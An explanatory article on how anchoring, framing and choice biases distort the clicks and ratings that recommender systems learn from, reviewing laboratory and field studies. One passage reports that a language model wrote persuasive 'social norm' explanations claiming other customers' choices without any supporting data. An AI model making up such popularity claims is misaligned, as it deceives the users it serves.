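# How users' behavioural biases mislead recommender systems that learn from clicks and ratings

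## What recommenders learn from, and what they assume about choice

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as films on a streaming service, products in a shop or posts in a social media feed. Most recommenders learn from users' past responses to predict how a user will respond to each item. People click, watch, buy and rate partly because of how much they value an item, but also because of where it was on the page, what its title led them to expect, which rating appeared beside it and how much of a hurry they were in. A recommender that ignores these other causes will treat the whole response as a measure of how much the user values the item.

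### The training loop

Training runs in a cycle. The platform logs users' responses, for example, that a user saw twelve films on Tuesday evening and clicked the third. Engineers fit a model to such logs from many users. Given a user, an item and a context (time of day, device, recent activity), the model outputs a score, often the probability of a click or a purchase. The platform scores a large pool of candidates and displays the top scorers in descending order. Users' responses to that list become training data for the next round.

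For a long time the standard way to compute the score was matrix factorisation, which became dominant in the years of the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that began in 2006. As De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe it, each user gets a list of numbers *p* and each item a list of numbers *q*, typically between 20 and 100 of them, and the score is the inner product:

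score = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*q*ₖ

Training adjusts all the numbers until the products fit the logged responses. One number may come to represent something like comedy versus drama, though nobody sets it by hand. In its basic form, the model has no separate term for the effect of a catchy title. If the title draws clicks, training moves the film's numbers closer to those of the users who clicked, just as it would if they had loved the film. Large platforms now mostly use neural networks to produce the lists of numbers for users and films, and these have the same problem.

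The social network X is a recent example of the loop in production. The trade outlet PPC Land reported that X published the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026. The code uses a user's past engagement (likes, replies, shares and other recorded activity) to predict their future engagement, and ranks posts by that prediction. PPC Land also reported that X had removed every hand-designed feature, so what the system learns about a user's taste comes from that history.

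### Clicks and ratings

The logged responses come in two kinds. An explicit rating is a score the user gives when asked, such as four stars out of five. Implicit feedback is behaviour the platform records without asking, such as clicks, viewing time and purchases. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR* that implicit feedback dominates in practice because it requires no effort from the user and almost any information system already has some. A web server, for instance, logs every page request.

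Implicit feedback is also one-sided. A purchase is some evidence of interest, but the absence of a purchase could mean that the user dislikes the item, has never seen it, or will buy it next month. Rendle and colleagues dealt with this by learning from pairs. For each user, their method (Bayesian Personalized Ranking, or BPR) pairs every item the user has viewed with every item the user has not, and assumes that the user prefers the viewed one. A user who has viewed 3 items in a catalogue of 1,000 thus supplies 3 × 997 = 2,991 assumed preferences. The model gives each item a score *x*, and the probability that the user prefers item *i* to item *j* is

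P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training then adjusts the scores to make the assumed preferences as probable as possible, with a penalty for extreme values.

Ratings also need interpretation, although they seem safer than clicks because the user has stated an opinion. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) recall the researcher Xavier Amatriain's 2011 complaint that star ratings only put items in order, yet recommenders routinely do arithmetic on them as though the steps between stars were equal.

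### The revealed-preference assumption

BPR's pairing rule is one use of the revealed-preference assumption, which holds that what people choose shows what they want. Recommender research shares this assumption with standard economics, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, call it "ubiquitous in the way user models are built". In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would move it out of reach.

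The assumption has some justification. In the same paper, Kleinberg and colleagues show that it holds when users decide reflectively at every step whether the next item is worth their time, so that longer sessions do mean happier users. A platform with a billion clicks and no survey answers may also have little else to start from. The problem is forgetting that it is an assumption. Said and colleagues complain that BPR and its successors, such as LightGCN, still rest on the idea that a small set of clicks reveals a true order of preference. Researchers make the same assumption when they evaluate their systems. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) says that the dominant measures, such as click-through rate, treat behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*,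 likewise finds that algorithmic systems often treat observed actions as revealed preferences.

*IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) recommends products with uncertain outcomes, such as shares, by learning how each user feels about risk. It learns this from the order in which the user clicks. The system assumes that the user prefers a product clicked earlier to one clicked later, and prefers the last product clicked to everything left unclicked. With eight shares on the screen and three clicks, this gives two comparisons among the clicked shares and five between the last clicked share and the rest. The system then looks for the utility function (a curve that assigns a value to each possible return) that agrees with these seven comparisons and differs as little as possible from its previous estimate.

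If some users start at the top of the page and work down, though, their click order reflects the layout, and IncVNM would treat it as evidence of their preferences. The system itself produced that layout by drawing products at random, with higher odds for those it already scored highly.

### Adding the presentation

Repairing the assumption takes one more symbol. Let *u* stand for the user's preference for an item, meaning how much the user values it on reflection, and let *z* stand for everything about the presentation and the user's state at that moment: place in the list, title, picture, displayed rating, neighbouring items, hurry. Then

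response = f(*u*, *z*)

The revealed-preference assumption drops *z* and reads a larger response as a larger *u*. (Whether people have a single settled *u* to recover is itself in dispute.)

The economists Salant and Rubinstein (2008) formalise this idea in *(A, f)*. In their model, a choice depends on both the set of options and a "frame", which is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot, the option that an online shop marks as the default, and a deadline.

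One of their models, a chooser with limited attention, can be applied to a row of films. A user likes documentaries best, then comedies, then thrillers, but looks at the thriller first, the comedy second and the documentary last, and has patience for only two. When all three are shown, the user picks the comedy. Without the thriller, the user picks the documentary. The log then shows that the user chose the comedy when the documentary was available, and the documentary when the comedy was available. No strict ranking of the three films can produce both choices, even though the user's taste never changed.

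Not everything in *z* misleads. Salant and Rubinstein exclude information that is relevant to a rational assessment, but recommenders display plenty of it. A high average rating beside a film is some evidence that the film is good, so a user who clicks because of it may be choosing sensibly. A tired user may get more out of a short video than a long one. Here, a behavioural bias is a systematic effect on choice from something that does not change the item's value to the user. Three families of bias come up repeatedly.

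**Anchoring** is the tendency for a later judgement to be pulled towards a number or example seen first. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked them whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate it. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. On a platform, the anchor may be the average score shown beside an item the user is about to rate.

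**Framing** is a change in how people respond to the same item when it is described or pictured differently. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) cites a health example in which women who read about the bad consequences of skipping breast self-examination were far more likely to take it up than women who read the equivalent positive message. In recommender systems, framing comes from titles and thumbnails.

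**Choice bias** here means distortions that come from which options users are shown, in what order and under what conditions. It includes the advantage of a high place in the list, the influence of neighbouring items, and the effects of impulse and hurry.

Other authors classify these biases differently. In *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem*, Schedl, Lesota and colleagues (2024) classify the influence of a displayed rating as "conformity bias" and illustrate anchoring with an expensive product that makes later ones look cheap when it is placed first.

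### Bias and noise

People also misclick, overlook things and change their minds for no reason anyone could model. These random errors are noise, and they are mostly harmless on a large platform because they average out, whereas bias does not. Suppose that, in a plain presentation, 10 percent of the users who see film A click it and 12 percent of those who see film B click it, and that these rates correctly reflect which film users value more. After 100 displays of each film, the chance error on each rate is about 3 percentage points, so A could easily come out ahead in the log. After a million displays of each, the error is about 0.03 points, far smaller than the 2-point gap between the films.

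Now let the presentation multiply some of the clicks by 1.5:

| Presentation | Click rate of A | Click rate of B | Order the recommender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 12% | B, A |
| A livelier page lifts both films | 15% | 18% | B, A |
| A striking picture lifts A only | 15% | 12% | A, B |

In the last row a million displays make matters worse, if anything. The recommender becomes almost certain of the wrong order.

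As the middle row shows, a bias that raises every item's clicks equally doesn't change the ranking. Neither does any other distortion that applies the same increasing function to all items. Raising all clicks equally does inflate the predicted rates, which could matter if the platform uses them for something other than ranking, such as deciding whether to send a notification. To reverse the order, a bias must affect items unequally, and by enough. Here, A's boost must exceed B's by more than 20 percent, the margin by which users prefer B.

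Unequal treatment does no lasting harm if it is random. If the platform gave each film the striking picture in a random half of its displays, A would average 12.5 percent and B 15 percent, so B would stay ahead. In practice, presentation is rarely random. A film keeps its title and usually its picture, and its place in the list depends on the recommender's earlier predictions. The biases to worry about are therefore those that vary with the item, its place or its presentation, and keep affecting the same item.

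Tests of recommenders do not always separate the two kinds of error. Wei and Liu tested IncVNM on a simulated investor who chose among 463 large American shares, eight at a time, over 580 rounds. To imitate human error, they randomly swapped two clicks, added one or deleted one in up to half of the rounds. The shares in IncVNM's top eight were on average about one place from their true rank with no errors, and a little over two places away with errors in half the rounds. A version of BPR that Wei and Liu adapted to the task was off by about 19 places under the same errors.

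That is good evidence of robustness to noise, but not evidence about bias, because none of the random errors favours the top of the page. Oddly, one of the paper's measures of success gives the fourth place in a list half the weight of the first because attention falls off down the list, yet the simulated investor who supplies the clicks gives all eight shares equal attention.

### Missing responses and distorted responses

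Researchers know that their data are biased, and recent papers describe a fairly standard set of biases. De Pasquale and colleagues list four prominent ones: selection (users choose what to interact with), exposure (users can respond only to what they see), position (items placed higher get more attention regardless of merit) and conformity (users follow the opinions of others). Islam (2026), in *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback*, focuses on position bias and popularity bias, the tendency of already popular items to get even more exposure.

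These lists mix two problems that need different fixes. Some responses are missing from the log, and not at random. Others are recorded with the wrong value.

Rating data are usually incomplete. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the MovieLens film dataset with about a million ratings from 6,040 users on 3,706 films, which cover less than 5 percent of the possible user-film pairs. About 20 percent of the films received some 65 percent of the ratings. Users tend to rate what they enjoyed and skip what they didn't, and Mansoury and colleagues found that high ratings were concentrated on the popular films.

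Every one of those ratings could be perfectly sincere and the average would still mislead. Say ten people watch a film, five think it deserves 5 stars and five think it deserves 2, so that the true average is 3.5. If four of the admirers bother to rate it and only one of the others does, the recorded average is 4.4. A common repair weights each rating by one divided by the probability that such a viewer leaves one. The four admirers then count for five people, the lone critic also counts for five, and the average returns to 3.5. (The method needs every kind of response to have some chance of turning up. As Said and colleagues point out, adjustments of this sort cannot assess a relevant item that the user never had a chance to see.)

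Suppose the critic saw the film's high average before rating it and gave it 3 stars instead of an honest 2. The same weighting produces an average of 4.0, because it multiplies the distorted rating by five. To correct that rating, an analyst would have to know how much a displayed average changes the ratings people give. They can seldom learn this from the log alone, because good films tend to have high averages and to receive high ratings. Measuring the effect requires an experiment that changes the displayed average but not the item.

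## How a displayed rating anchors the rating a user gives

An early experiment of this kind used films that people had already seen and rated. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked users to rate such films again. Users who saw no prediction were highly consistent with their earlier ratings. Others saw a "predicted" rating, which was really their own earlier rating moved up or down by one point, and their new ratings moved in the same direction. (Users could also detect systems that manipulated their predictions, which may limit how far a platform could push this unnoticed.)

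A weakness of this design is that users rate from memory. Someone who saw a film a year ago may not recall how much they liked it, so a displayed rating is a reasonable hint. It would be more surprising if the displayed rating also changed how people rated something they finished watching a minute ago.

### Three laboratory studies

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested this in three experiments.

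In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars, in half-star steps. Most of them saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them. The experimenters had actually assigned this prediction at random, giving some people 4.5 stars and others 1.5. Some saw it before the episode and some afterwards, just before rating. The control group, which saw no prediction, gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. People who saw 4.5 before watching gave it 3.48, and people who saw 1.5 before watching gave it 2.78.

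The second study, with 197 people, used a working recommender. For each person, it picked a programme they had not seen and that it predicted they would rate between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. The screen showed the real prediction, the prediction plus 1.5 stars, the prediction minus 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Because people watched different programmes, the experimenters measured how far each rating was from the real prediction. On average, ratings were 0.40 stars above it after a raised display and 0.12 below it after a lowered one. When the screen showed the real prediction, ratings averaged 0.13 stars above it, almost the same as the 0.14 when no prediction was shown.

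The third study used jokes so that each person could rate many items. After rating 50 jokes to train the recommender, 61 people rated 40 more with a predicted rating shown beside each. Ten of those predictions were real, and the other thirty were raised or lowered by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. People's ratings shifted in the same direction as the alterations, roughly linearly, by 0.35 stars for each star of alteration.

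The size of the effect varied more than that single figure suggests. In every study the highest and lowest displays were three stars apart, so dividing the resulting difference in ratings by three gives a comparable number for each:

| What people rated | Displayed prediction | Difference in ratings, high minus low | Shift per displayed star |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV episode | Invented, shown before watching | 0.70 | 0.23 |
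| TV episode | Invented, shown after watching | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| TV episode | Invented, from a system "in its early stages" | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| TV episodes | Real, then altered | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | Real, then altered | 1.06 | 0.35 |

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work and gives 0.35 stars as the general size of the effect. That figure matches the results for jokes, but the television studies suggest little more than half as much. Perhaps twenty minutes of television leaves people with a firmer opinion than a joke does, or perhaps rating forty jokes in a row, each with a number next to it, encourages people to rely on the number. The studies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

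### The pull as a formula

The straight line in the joke study suggests a simple formula. Let *u* be the rating the user would have given without seeing a prediction, *p* the displayed prediction and *r* the rating the user actually gives. Then

*r* = *u* + *a*(*p* − *u*)

where *a* is the strength of the anchor. A user with *a* = 0 ignores the display and a user with *a* = 1 copies it. Take a viewer who thinks a film deserves 2 stars and sees a prediction of 4.5. With *a* = 0.35, the rating becomes 2 + 0.35 × 2.5 = 2.9, and if the site accepts only whole stars the viewer probably clicks 3. With *a* = 0.2, as in the television studies, it becomes 2.5.

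The formula implies that a correct prediction does not distort the rating, because *p* − *u* is then zero, and the second study agrees with this. The formula fits less well for jokes, where people who saw the real prediction rated on average 0.2 stars below it. It also ignores the large differences between people. In the joke study, the correlation between the alterations and each person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people barely responded to the display and others followed it closely.

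Adomavicius and colleagues call this effect *preference pollution*, meaning that recommendations influence the preferences users state after consuming an item, when designers expect no such influence. The recommender needs the viewer's independent rating of 2 stars to learn from. It instead receives 2.9, which partly reflects its own prediction and so makes the recommender look more accurate than it is.

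### Prices and choices

Participants in a laboratory lose nothing by giving careless ratings. To address this, Adomavicius and colleagues ran experiments, published in 2018, in which people could buy digital songs at a price they named themselves, between 0 and 99 cents. Each song came with a predicted rating, which the experimenters had left unchanged, raised or lowered. Raising the prediction by one star increased the price people were willing to pay by almost 20 percent. This happened even when people had to listen to a sample first.

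Recommendations without a predicted rating can also influence choices. In *Investigating Mere-Presence Effects of Recommendations on the Consumer Choice Process*, Köcher, Jannach and colleagues (2016) built two fictitious online shops. They asked 164 people to pick one of 18 backpacks and 239 people to pick one of 24 hotels. Half of them saw a clearly marked recommendation, which the experimenters had chosen at random.

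People chose the recommended item about as often as expected by chance (6.7 percent against 5.6 for backpacks, and 3.8 against 4.2 for hotels), but they tended to choose items that resembled it. When the recommended backpack weighed between 1.7 and 2.8 kilograms, the chosen one weighed 2.26 on average. When the recommended one weighed between 2.9 and 4.0, the average was 2.60. The recommended item's price had a similar effect in both shops, as did a recommended hotel's distance from the city centre, but its star category did not. Köcher and colleagues suggest that people may already have had a star category in mind.

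A recommender trained on these choices would infer that some customers like heavy backpacks, even though its own random recommendations caused the difference. Checking how often users accept recommendations would not reveal the problem, because the acceptance rate was close to chance. Most participants were students and none spent money, so the drift could be much larger or smaller in a real shop.

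### Why the number has an effect

Adomavicius and colleagues list five possible explanations, and which of them is right matters for the choice of remedy.

One possible explanation is uncertainty. A user who is unsure of their opinion starts from the displayed rating and adjusts it only until it seems plausible. They therefore stop near the top of the plausible range if the displayed rating is 4.5 and near the bottom if it is 1.5. This explains the results for re-rated films well. Adomavicius and colleagues doubt that it explains the other results, arguing that people can hardly be unsure about a joke they have just read. That argument seems to overlook that a person can know a joke was funny and still not know whether it was worth three stars or three and a half.

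A related explanation is biased recall, in which seeing a rating leads users to remember the parts of an experience that fit it. Someone who sees 4.5, for example, remembers the good scenes. This is plausible for old films and possible for a television episode, but the effect was largest for jokes, which offer much less to recall selectively.

A third possible explanation is priming, in which seeing the number beforehand changes the experience itself. If priming were the main cause, a prediction shown before the episode should have influenced ratings more than one shown afterwards. The gap was 0.70 stars when the prediction came before and 0.55 when it came after, a difference well within what chance would produce. With about thirty people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate priming effect. It still shows that anchoring can occur without priming, because a number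 shown after the episode cannot have changed the experience of watching it.

Users may also treat the prediction as information about the right rating. In the first television study, some people read that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. For them the gap shrank to 0.25 stars, too small to distinguish from zero. The journal version of the three studies, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), concludes that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems and so is not purely numerical. The 0.45-star reduction in the gap is weak evidence for this, because the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.35 stars on that change.

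Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, varied trust more directly. Thirty people listened to ten-second excerpts of songs they had already classed as liked or disliked. Before each excerpt, one of three recommenders displayed a prediction of whether they would like or dislike it. The three recommenders were right 80, 50 and 20 percent of the time. Nobody told the participants this, but within ten songs they trusted the more accurate systems more. A "dislike" prediction lowered the ratings of liked songs by 0.78 points on a scale from 1 to 9, and a "like" prediction raised the ratings of disliked songs by 0.55.

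If people used the cues only as evidence, those from the 20 percent system should have had no effect, or even the opposite effect, since they were wrong four times in five. The main analysis detected no difference between the systems. A second analysis, which compared each song's rating with its rating under the 50 percent system, found that "dislike" cues lowered ratings by 0.26 points more when they came from the 80 percent system than when they came from the 20 percent one, but found no such difference for "like" cues. Trust may therefore strengthen the effect of negative predictions in particular, but the evidence comes from only thirty people and from a follow-up to an analysis that had found no difference.

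The last explanation is that a number in stars influences an answer in stars more than an answer in some other form. The song-buying experiments show that the scales don't have to match, since a prediction in stars changed people's offers in cents. But the experiments with different displays later confirmed that matching scales make the effect larger.

None of the five accounts for all the results alone, and several may operate together.

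### When following the prediction is sensible

Suppose a user's own impression of a programme is a rough guide to how much they value it, perhaps because they were tired or saw only one episode. The prediction, which draws on many other people's ratings, is another rough guide. If the two have unrelated errors, the best estimate is a weighted average of them, and the prediction should get the weight

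*a* = *V*(own) / (*V*(own) + *V*(prediction))

where each *V* is an average squared error. The result has exactly the same form as the anchoring formula, so a user with *a* = 0.35 could be reasoning perfectly well.

A weight of 0.35 is sensible only if *V*(own) is 0.54 times *V*(prediction), which makes the user's typical error about 73 percent of the recommender's. For a later experiment on jokes, reported in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) built a recommender whose predictions missed by 0.68 stars on average. With that recommender, a user's own impression of a joke would have to be off by about half a star to justify the weight. An error that large is hard to believe when users are rating how much they enjoyed a joke just now, but easier to believe when they are judging a whole series from its first episode. A row of empty stars doesn't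 specify which of these judgments the user should make.

In most of the experiments people could not know that the predictions were false, so some of the shift in their ratings may have been reasonable. But the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment carried no information and still moved people's estimates. Either way, the recommender already has the prediction, so if it treats a rating that partly repeats the prediction as new evidence, it counts the same information twice.

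### Average ratings and the user's own last rating

Many sites display the average of other people's ratings, sometimes alongside a prediction of the user's own rating. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues compared the two in a laboratory experiment (*Effects of Personalized Recommendations Versus Aggregate Ratings on Post-Consumption Preference Responses*, 2022). Each biased users' ratings by a similar amount when shown alone. Showing both together did not increase the bias, and the personal prediction tended to have more influence than the average.

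A site that removed its personal predictions but kept the averages would therefore probably do little to reduce anchoring. The lack of any added effect from showing both numbers is also weak evidence against the idea that users treat them as information, because two independent sources should be more persuasive than one. However, users may assume that both numbers come from much the same data.

A user's own previous rating can also act as an anchor. Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012), in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, looked for this effect in a million MovieLens ratings and about 27,000 from WikiLens, a smaller site where people rated things such as beers. After rating a very poor film (average rating below 2), MovieLens users gave the next film 2.72 stars on average, compared with 4.16 after an outstanding one (average rating above 4.5).

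Nearly all of the 1.44-star gap comes from the order in which people rated films. Someone who has just rated a bad film tends to rate another bad film next. On average, ratings were only 0.05 stars below the film's average after a bad film and 0.03 above it after an outstanding one.

Yang and colleagues then examined the sequence of each user's ratings, adjusted for the user's and the item's averages. Neighbouring ratings were positively correlated for more than 70 percent of users, but for less than half when the researchers shuffled each user's ratings into a random order. The extra correlation was about 0.08 for neighbouring ratings and shrank slowly as ratings got further apart in the sequence. This suggests that earlier ratings influence later ones. However, shuffling also removes other patterns, such as a good mood that lasts an evening or a run of films by a favourite director, so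 this analysis cannot establish causation as the laboratory studies can.

### Changing the display

In their 2019 experiments, Adomavicius and colleagues tested whether a different display could remove the effect. They compared seven displays, again using jokes, and raised or lowered the predictions by one star. The table gives the average difference between ratings after a raised prediction and after a lowered one.

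| Display | Difference in ratings (stars) |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Two-way verdict | 0.45 |

No display eliminated the effect, though the best ones cut it by around 40 percent compared with a precise number. In Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game*, Jesse Bockstedt, one of the experimenters, recommends graphics such as a scale from "hate it" to "love it". Precise and vague displays had practically the same effect in the table, so the data do not support Bockstedt's claim in the same article that making a number less specific reduced the bias considerably.

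The users in this experiment answered in numbers, so graphical displays could have helped either because people process pictures differently or because the pictures did not match the answer scale. A second experiment varied both the display and the answer format. The gap was 0.79 stars when both were numerical and 0.70 when both were graphical. It was 0.49 for a graphical display with a numerical answer and 0.55 for a numerical display with a graphical answer. Matching the formats had a detectable effect, but using graphics did not, which suggests that much of the graphics' earlier advantage came from the mismatch.

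Sites often display their own rating next to the control where users enter theirs. Adomavicius and colleagues collected screenshots of IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes doing this. Netflix later began showing its predictions as a "percent match" and asking users for a thumbs up or down. This at least puts the prediction and the user's rating on different scales, although Adomavicius and colleagues mention that only as something worth testing.

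Hiding the prediction on the rating screen is probably not enough to prevent anchoring. In the first television study, people who saw the prediction before watching still gave ratings closer to it more than twenty minutes later. When Adomavicius and colleagues reviewed the research, it was still unknown whether the effect lasts for a day or a month.

A more promising change is to recommend items without showing predicted ratings. A top-N list displays the items that the recommender ranks highest for a user, such as the top ten. In experiments, Adomavicius and colleagues compared top-N lists that showed a predicted rating beside each item with lists that didn't. The lists with ratings produced the usual bias, but those without ratings had no detectable effect on what users later said about the items, whether the lists were personal or based on average ratings.

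This test may have been less sensitive than the earlier experiments, which compared a high prediction with a low one. It compared a recommendation with no recommendation, since a site is unlikely to list its ten worst suggestions. Cheung and colleagues also found that a plain "like" or "dislike" cue changed ratings without any number. Leaving out the number may therefore work mainly because the list no longer indicates how much the user will like each item. But without that indication, users can't tell whether the first film in a list of ten is a likely favourite or only the best of a poor selection.

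### Correcting ratings afterwards

Platforms also hold years of ratings from users who saw predictions or averages. If every user had the same anchor strength, a correction would be simple. Solving the formula for *u* gives

*u* = (*r* − *a* × *p*) / (1 − *a*)

If a user gives a rating of 3.5 after seeing a prediction of 4.5, *a* = 0.35 gives a *u* of about 3.0. But the correct *u* is 3.5 if this user ignores predictions, and 2.0 if the user's *a* is 0.6. People varied so widely in the joke study that applying the average *a* to everybody would make some ratings less accurate. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls this kind of correction "very problematic", most likely because anchoring differs so much between users and items.

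*Modeling the Assimilation-Contrast Effects in Online Product Rating Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and Lui, 2017) proposes a model in which a displayed rating can either pull a user's rating towards it or push it away. The model is based on a psychological theory that people who find a product roughly as good as they expected adjust their opinion towards the expectation (assimilation), while people who find it very different exaggerate the difference (contrast). For example, a diner might give one star to a much-praised restaurant that turns out to be ordinary.

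The model first uses earlier ratings to estimate what a new customer expects, *e*, and separately estimates the product's quality, *q*. It then relates the gap between them to a shift in the customer's rating:

*r* = *v* + *s*(*e* − *q*)

Here *v* is the customer's own opinion and *s* is the shift for a gap of that size. Subtracting the estimated shift from *r* gives an estimate of *v*.

As an invented example, suppose a product's quality is 3.5 stars and its earlier ratings lead people to expect 4.0. The gap is small, so customers assimilate, and the model might estimate that they rate the product 0.2 stars too high. It would then correct a rating of 4.0 to 3.8. Now suppose a product's quality is 3.0 and people expect 4.6. The gap is 1.6, and the model might estimate that disappointed customers rate such products 0.3 stars too low. It would then correct a rating of 2.5 to 2.8. The simple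 anchoring formula would lower the 2.5, because it always corrects for a pull towards the displayed number.

According to Adomavicius and colleagues, the model improved predictions of ratings somewhat, but assimilation and contrast are still conjectures that need testing in the laboratory or the field. The joke study gives some reason for doubt, since its effect was still linear when the displayed rating was wrong by 1.5 stars, with no sign of a reversal. Selection could also produce what looks like contrast. If disappointed customers are more likely than satisfied ones to leave a rating, overpraised products will collect low ratings even if nobody exaggerates.

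A model can predict ratings well without recovering what users really thought, because those ratings are themselves distorted. The estimate of quality has a similar weakness, because it comes from the same ratings that the model is trying to correct. *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems’ Performance* reports empirical evidence that historical ratings alone are unlikely to be enough to correct the distortion effectively.

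A platform could collect the missing evidence by varying the display at random, but hiding the prediction from some users while they are choosing would change who watches the film, and the two groups' opinions may differ for that reason alone. In the laboratory, experimenters avoided this problem by assigning what everyone watched. The closest equivalent on a live service is to vary what appears on the rating screen after users have watched something. That would measure the influence of a number shown at the moment of rating, but not the influence of a number users saw before watching.

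## How wording and pictures change clicks on the same item

Users rate an item after watching or reading it, but they click on it when they have seen only a title, a picture and perhaps a line explaining why it is there. Editors, sellers and platforms can change all of these without changing the item. If clicks rise after such a change, users are responding to how the item is presented.

Wording alone can change people's preferences, even when the information stays the same. Shoppers prefer beef labelled "75% lean" to the same beef labelled "25% fat", although either label can be worked out from the other. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) cites this example from earlier research.

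Other wording misleads people about what they will get. Clickbait here means an attractive title or picture on content that disappoints. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Click the Bait*, cite a headline announcing that McDonald's would stop serving the Big Mac. The article was about a single new branch in Paris that had replaced burgers with bagels and coffee. Readers who clicked were acting sensibly given the headline, but they could judge the article only after opening it, so their clicks reflected what they expected rather than what they thought of the article.

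### Field tests of headlines and thumbnails

The news site Upworthy tested headlines on its visitors between January 2013 and April 2015. Editors wrote several headlines for an article, sometimes with different pictures, and each visitor saw one version at random. According to *TEA-Time* (2026), the public archive holds 32,487 of these tests, in which visitors were assigned to versions more than 538 million times. As *LOLA* (2024) points out, visitors could not see the article until they clicked, so its content could not have affected whether they did.

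The individual tests were small. *LOLA* reports an average of 3,569 displays and 54 clicks per version, a click rate of 1.52 percent. Chance alone makes a count of 54 vary by about 7 in either direction, so two equally good headlines could easily get 47 and 61 clicks. An editor would need a gap of about 20 clicks to be fairly confident that one headline was better.

Pooling many tests avoids this problem. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), for example, uses 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not, which makes it possible to estimate the average effect of asking a question. Researchers also have to discard part of the archive because, for about half a year, a technical fault sent one version at a time to everybody, so differences between headlines were mixed with differences between times of day. The archive's maintainers estimate that this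 affected about 22 percent of the tests.

Many short videos have no thumbnail chosen by their maker, and one large platform used to show a frame from the middle of the video. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google that tries several frames from each video on users and increasingly shows the most successful one. In a randomised comparison with the middle frame, the system raised the "satisfied" click-through rate by 1.72 percent and satisfied engagement by 3.23 percent. These measures reflect longer viewing and actions such as likes, as well as clicks. Showing one of the candidate frames at random lowered the satisfied click-through rate by 0.86 percent.

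These effects are small, but they are averages over an enormous number of videos, and many of those videos may have frames that look alike. A ranking depends on the effect for each video, which could be far larger. All the frames also came from the video itself, and the system counted a display as a success only if the user went on to watch. A picture staged only to attract clicks could have a bigger effect on clicks counted whether or not the user watches.

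### Explanations written to persuade

Many recommenders also show a sentence or two on why they suggest an item. Halimeh and colleagues tested how the wording of these explanations affects choices. They asked 262 people to choose an instant coffee and 267 to choose a hotel. Each person first stated their preferences and then saw four options that matched them equally well. Two of the four had a sustainability feature (eco-friendly packaging for coffee, an environmental certificate for hotels). The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations in one of four styles.

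| Style of explanation | What it contained about sustainability | People choosing a sustainable option |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | Nothing | 51% |
| Plain disclosure | The name of the feature | 54% |
| Benefit framing | The good that the feature does | 69% |
| Social norm | A claim that other customers chose the item for this feature | 67% |

Plain disclosure did not detectably affect choices, but the other two styles did. The results were similar for coffee and hotels. Satisfaction with the choice was about the same in every group, between 5.78 and 5.93 on a seven-point scale. A recommender trained on these choices would rate people who saw the benefit framing as more concerned about sustainability than people who saw the plain version, although random assignment makes such a difference very unlikely.

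The conditions favoured a large effect. Nobody paid for anything, the screen showed no prices or real brands, and the four options were equally good on the features people had asked for. People had little else to base a decision on, so a sentence about landfill could easily change their choice.

The benefit framing also added information instead of only rewording a fact. Participants read, for instance, that recyclable packaging reduces landfill waste, or that a Green Key certificate means a hotel actively reduces environmental harm, which was new information for anyone who had never heard of Green Key. Halimeh and colleagues tested only positive wording, so their study, unlike the beef-label example, does not compare gains with losses.

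The social-norm result has a more serious problem. The prompt gave the language model the user's preferences and the item's attributes, but no figures on what other customers had chosen. The researchers found that 99.2 percent of the statements about packaging and certificates were accurate, but they did not check the claims about other customers. People may therefore have been responding to invented claims about an item's popularity, which are closer to clickbait than to a harmless change of wording.

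### When wording makes little difference

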